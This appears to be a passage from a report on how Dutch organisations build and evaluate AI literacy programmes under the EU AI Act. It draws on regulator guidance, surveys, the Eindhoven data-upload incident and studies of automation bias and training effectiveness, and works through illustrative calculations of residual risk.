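Training will not end the use of unapproved chatbots either. In a survey covered in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, most respondents said they understood the risks of unapproved tools but used them anyway, because the approved ones did not meet their needs or their employer had not provided a suitable one. About 14% did not know whether their work tools were approved. A clear list of permitted tools would help that 14%, but the others need a better tool. If the lecturer still uses a private account after the course, the university should review the tools it provides before booking another course.

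Finally, the organisation keeps records of its approach and progress, which also help if a supervisory authority asks for proof. For the admissions staff, it should keep the test cases and results as well as the attendance list, since it will need them in the last step.

### Step 4: evaluate and adjust

The AP suggests periodic reports, internal or external audits, or further measurements of staff knowledge, and gives the example of a company that surveys its employees every year. Whichever method it uses, the organisation has to measure the same thing as in the baseline. If the university tested its admissions staff on planted errors in the first step, it cannot learn from a satisfaction survey after the course whether they have improved. It should retest them on new cases of similar difficulty, because people remember the old ones.

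Suppose the staff now catch 70% of the errors. The invented figures then look like this:

| Per year | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outcomes from the assessment (5%) | 50 | 50 |
| Errors that staff catch | 20 (40%) | 35 (70%) |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 15 |

The column on the left is the baseline, without which the university could not tell whether 15 errors were an improvement. The 15 errors that still pass are the residual risk, the risk that remains after measures have taken effect. The AP lists the analysis of residual risk under this step but does not explain how to do it. In this example the calculation is simple:

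errors that pass = applicants × error rate × (1 − share that staff catch)

After training, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 15 wrong decisions a year. It does not include the percentage of staff who completed the course. If all the reviewers finished the course and still caught 40% of the errors, the university could report a completion rate of 100% while 30 applicants a year received a wrong decision. The completion rate shows that the university delivered the training, but not the staff's starting level or how much harm is left.

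The university could also press the supplier to improve the assessment. If the supplier halved the error rate, untrained staff would also let through 15 errors (1,000 × 0.025 × 0.60), and this might be cheaper than training them. If the number of applicants doubled, 30 errors would pass again with equally skilled staff. This is one reason the AP advises that literacy has to grow with an organisation's use of AI.

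The calculation leaves out correct outcomes that staff wrongly reverse, which may happen more often once they have learned that the assessment makes errors. Of the 1,000 outcomes, 950 were correct. If staff reversed none of these before the training and 2% after it, they would create 19 new errors. Together with the 15 errors they missed, that makes 34 wrong decisions, compared with 30 before the training. The test cases must therefore include correct outcomes, and the university should count how many of them staff reverse.

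A much lighter check is enough for the lecturer. Once a term, a colleague could read a sample of the generated teaching material and count the false claims that reached students. If the count does not fall, the lecturer may lack the time to check sources, which another course would not solve.

The results should go in the management reports, as the AP recommends. The board then has to decide whether 15 wrong decisions a year are acceptable. If they are not, it can add a second reviewer, make it easier for applicants to appeal, or stop using the assessment. An evaluation that never leads to changes has failed, even if the reports arrive on time every year. Since the plan is a cycle, the university should then return to the register, which probably lacks the systems it has bought since the last update.

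### The government's own blueprint

*Blauwdruk AI-geletterdheidsprogramma* (van Ham, van Deijck et al., 2025) is central government's more detailed template for its own organisations. It has seven phases. An organisation goes through preparation, analysis, design and launch once, then repeats execution, evaluation and redesign. The content largely matches the AP's plan, but each phase comes with a table of actions, tools and expected results, which makes the blueprint easier to hand to a project manager.

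Van Ham and colleagues are also more specific about measurement. They want an organisation to choose its indicators during the design phase, before the first training round, and to decide who owns them and how often that person reports. They divide staff into groups by high, medium or low risk, and recommend training "AI champions" in each team to pass on the problems their colleagues run into. They write that a single course on opportunities and risks, or on writing prompts, is not enough. This advice predates the amendment of Article 4 but remains sound for anyone whose staff work with something like the admissions assessment.

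The blueprint's weak point is its baseline, which relies on a self-assessment that staff repeat in shorter form during the evaluation. After a course, people may rate themselves higher because they have learned something or because they feel more confident. Van Ham and colleagues partly make up for this by adding audits and incident reports to the evaluation. An organisation could keep the blueprint's phases and tables but replace the self-assessment with a test on real cases for the few groups in the high-risk category.

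## Judging whether a programme works: surveys, incidents and studies of training

Only about one in five of the organisations that answered the AP's call for input said they monitored AI literacy. The share among all Dutch organisations is probably lower, because organisations chose whether to answer. There are few proven programmes to copy, so anyone looking for one has to rely partly on incidents and on research from other countries.

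### The AP's call for input

In April 2025, two months after Article 4 began to apply, the AP invited organisations to describe how they were working on AI literacy. It discussed the first answers at a June seminar about collaborating on AI literacy. It also published them to give others practical ideas, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *First results call for AI literacy* (2025). In its second guide, published that October, the AP gave percentages for two of the questions but did not say how many organisations had answered.

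| Question | Yes | Somewhat | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI literacy currently on the agenda of the organisation's leadership? | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Does the organisation currently monitor AI literacy? | 22% | 45% | 33% |

The AP's chart on monitoring is easy to misread. The bottom row is based on PPC Land's reading of the chart, which fits the AP's own remark that a small share of organisations monitor their progress.

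Both questions leave respondents to decide what counts. A board that discussed AI literacy once, briefly, could answer "yes" to the first, and an organisation that keeps attendance lists could answer "somewhat" to the second. The AP also assumes that many respondents are frontrunners, and an organisation that has done nothing about AI literacy has little reason to write to its regulator about it.

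A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that organisations that monitor literacy were *k* times as likely to respond as those that do not, and that a share *s* of the respondents monitor it. The share among all organisations is then:

true share = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

If *k* were 3, the 22% who monitor literacy would correspond to about 9% of all organisations, and the 54% with literacy on the leadership's agenda to about 28%. Nobody knows the real value of *k*, and more respondents would not reveal it. The percentages are therefore no use as a benchmark, and an organisation that monitors literacy "somewhat" cannot conclude from them that it is average.

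Comparisons between the two answers are more reliable because they concern the same group. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 32% of them had AI literacy on the leadership's agenda but did not fully monitor it, even though respondents were likely frontrunners. The AP found that respondents were still experimenting with baseline measurements and ways to evaluate their programmes, and that most were at an early stage.

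Respondents told the AP that literacy work often starts with individual employees, and AI use seems to spread in a similar way. According to the Flemish government, the initiative came mainly from individual employees in 48.9% of companies that used AI, and from management in 28.4%. If the enthusiast who introduces a chatbot also teaches colleagues about it, the lessons may well concentrate on what the chatbot can do. That person also rarely has the authority to test colleagues or look at their mistakes, which may partly explain why so few organisations monitor literacy.

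The AP announced a targeted survey of Dutch organisations and a second seminar for 2026. It does not appear to have published any survey results by early December. The survey would be most useful if the AP selected organisations at random and asked what they measure, since organisations can mean very different things by "somewhat".

### What other Dutch studies add

The CTIVD, which supervises the Dutch intelligence services, can investigate them without relying on voluntary participation. In 2025 and 2026 it examined how the general service (AIVD) and the military service (MIVD) use AI and automated data analysis. In *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), a summary of its report 86, the CTIVD said that both services were developing and applying these techniques faster than they introduced the necessary rules, safeguards and AI literacy.

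The services also lacked central direction and an overview of their AI systems. The CTIVD had already warned in 2020 that they had trouble translating law and policy into daily practice, and it found that they still did. Both are unusual organisations, so the finding cannot be extended to a housing association or a web shop. But it is stronger evidence than an organisation's description of itself, because it comes from an outside investigation. It also suggests that training would solve only part of the problem, since an analyst cannot apply rules that the service has not yet written.

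The TNO monitor of generative AI in government lists limited AI literacy as one of twelve obstacles. Hoekstra and colleagues based the list on 17 interviews with 20 people, mostly innovation managers, and note that this group is not representative. The managers mainly worried that colleagues knew too little to innovate, for example because policy staff did not see what generative AI could do for them. This is close to the narrow view of literacy that the AP warned the cabinet about. One respondent did describe a gap in responsible use, saying that the organisation had an ethical framework but nobody knew what was in it.

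The monitor also contains a sign of poor understanding that does not rely on people's opinions of their colleagues. Hoekstra and colleagues compared how public bodies had classified their AI applications in the government's algorithm register. The municipality of Zeist and the Dutch media regulator had registered their use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as a high-risk AI system, while five other organisations, including the province of Groningen, had put it in the lowest of the three categories. Some of this difference may be justified, because the category depends on how an organisation uses a system. But if some of these bodies misunderstood the categories, they will also set the wrong priorities for training, since the AP's plan starts from the risk of each system.

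For *AI-Radar 2026* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (the justice ministry) tried to measure AI literacy among its own staff by asking employees of the central department and several agencies whether they used AI, how they rated their skills and whether they had taken AI training. Such a poll is a quick way to find departments that no course has reached, but it cannot establish whether the courses work, partly because the people who signed up may already have been the most interested.

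Workers seem to want more training. In KPMG's *AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025), fewer than a third of Dutch employees who use AI at work said they had received enough. KPMG sells advice on AI, and employees may misjudge how much training is enough.

### Missing knowledge, rules or tools

Incidents are better evidence than opinions because something has actually gone wrong. However, according to edition 6 of the AP's risk report, incidents with algorithms and AI often stay hidden, and organisations learn too little from those that do come to light. The AP rated progress on this point as insufficient.

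In December 2025 the municipality of Eindhoven disclosed that employees had uploaded files containing personal data to public AI sites such as ChatGPT. A check covering 30 days that autumn found youth care documents and CVs among the files. The municipality reported a data breach to the AP and blocked the public sites, but still let staff use Copilot within its own secure environment.

Low AI literacy is only one possible cause. Some employees may not have realised where the files would go. Others may not have known which files the municipality allowed them to use, and would have needed a clear rule more than a course. Others may have known both things but had a 60-page file to summarise by the end of the day and no approved tool as good as the one they used. The municipality cannot tell from the files alone which explanation is right, so it would have to ask the people involved.

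Survey figures suggest that a lack of knowledge is rarely the only reason workers use private AI accounts. *Helft werknemers gebruikt privé-ai voor werk* (Geuyen, 2026) reported on Alert Online, an annual Dutch study of cybersecurity behaviour. Almost half of workers used private AI accounts or apps for their work, and more than a third used AI tools without their organisation's permission or knowledge. Because the practice is so common, it probably meets a need that employers have not addressed.

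Several public bodies in the TNO interviews had reached the same conclusion. One saw its staff's use of ChatGPT rise enormously and decided to offer a safe alternative instead of banning it. A respondent at another expected that staff would get around a block and the organisation would then lose sight of what they were doing. A third lets employees use the AI tools it provides without further thought, but anyone who finds a tool elsewhere is responsible for it and has to follow a long list of conditions. Employees need very little AI literacy to follow this rule, which is probably its main strength. The rule is safe with regard to where the data go, but its weakness is that approved tools can still give wrong answers, so employees do need to think about the output.

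### Whether training changes behaviour

The AP's approach assumes that people who understand AI better will cause less harm with it. A trial among doctors in Pakistan shows the limits of this assumption. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. The physicians then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The other half received advice without errors.

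The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group's average includes three cases in which the advice was correct. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice the gap between the averages. The physicians were qualified and had just spent 20 hours learning about the technology, far more than most employers offer.

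All 44 physicians in the trial had taken the training, so the results do not show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But the trial does show that automation bias can persist after a thorough course, so the AP's example university has good reason to retest its admissions staff. The university could also build one of their training exercises into the software, by hiding the assessment's outcome until reviewers have recorded their own judgement. This would still work when reviewers are tired or have forgotten the course.

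People who know more about AI may be worse at judging their own work with it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident and less accurate about how well they had done.

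This is a correlation, so it does not show that literacy training causes overconfidence. Confident people may be more inclined to learn about AI, or to describe themselves as knowledgeable. The participants also had little to lose if they were wrong, unlike a recruiter or a nurse. Even so, the result strengthens the case against relying on self-assessment, which the government's blueprint uses for its baseline and the justice ministry used in its poll. A better exercise is to have employees estimate how many errors they found in a set of test cases and then show them the real number.

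Neither experiment took place in an ordinary workplace. The closest large workplace study concerns phishing, where employees also have to resist a quick and convenient action. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training fell for the messages less often than those who did not, but by less than two percentage points. Those who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than colleagues who had taken it longer ago.

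Employees who upload files to a chatbot haven't been tricked into it, as victims of phishing have, so a clear rule about personal data might have more effect than a warning about suspicious links. But respondents to the AP's call wanted to add AI literacy to their existing cybersecurity training, and the hospital study gives them little reason to expect much from an annual module. If they combine the two, they should at least count uploads to chatbots before and after the training.

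An organisation can get stronger evidence from its own programme by training staff in stages. The university could train a randomly chosen half of its admissions staff in September, give all of them the same test cases in December, and train the other half in January. If the trained half finds clearly more errors, the course is the likely reason, because new software or a busy period would have affected both groups. With only a handful of reviewers, chance could still produce a large difference. Staggering the training costs almost nothing extra, since few organisations can train everybody in the same week.

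### Literacy alongside other measures

The studies could be read as an argument for spending the training budget on technical measures. An employee cannot upload a patient file to a site that the employer has blocked, however little that employee knows about AI. The difficulty is that some people will find another way, as the respondent in the TNO interviews expected. Suppose that employees of an organisation upload 200 files with personal data to public chatbots each month, 150 from work computers and 50 from private phones. A block stops the uploads from work computers, but 30 of them move to phones. Training reduces uploads by a quarter wherever they take place. With these invented numbers, the results are:

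| Measure | Uploads per month |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Training only | 150 |
| Block only | 80 |
| Block and training | 60 |

The block prevents more uploads than training does, so an organisation that can fund only one of the two would do better to choose the block. Training still prevents 20 uploads a month that the block cannot stop. An approved tool would probably reduce the number further, because staff would have much less reason to use their phones. Training would be the better choice if the block pushed most of the uploads onto phones, which an anonymous staff survey could check after the block is introduced.

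The AP never proposed literacy as a substitute for such measures. Its plan combines training with governance, transparency and the monitoring of systems. These also require people who understand AI, including those who decide which tools to approve and which sites to block. At Eindhoven, someone had to know to look for files on public AI sites before the municipality could find any.

Technical measures also do little about errors in a system that employees are supposed to use, so a person still has to recognise a wrong outcome. The university cannot block its own admissions assessment, and the physicians in Pakistan were free to consult the chatbot.
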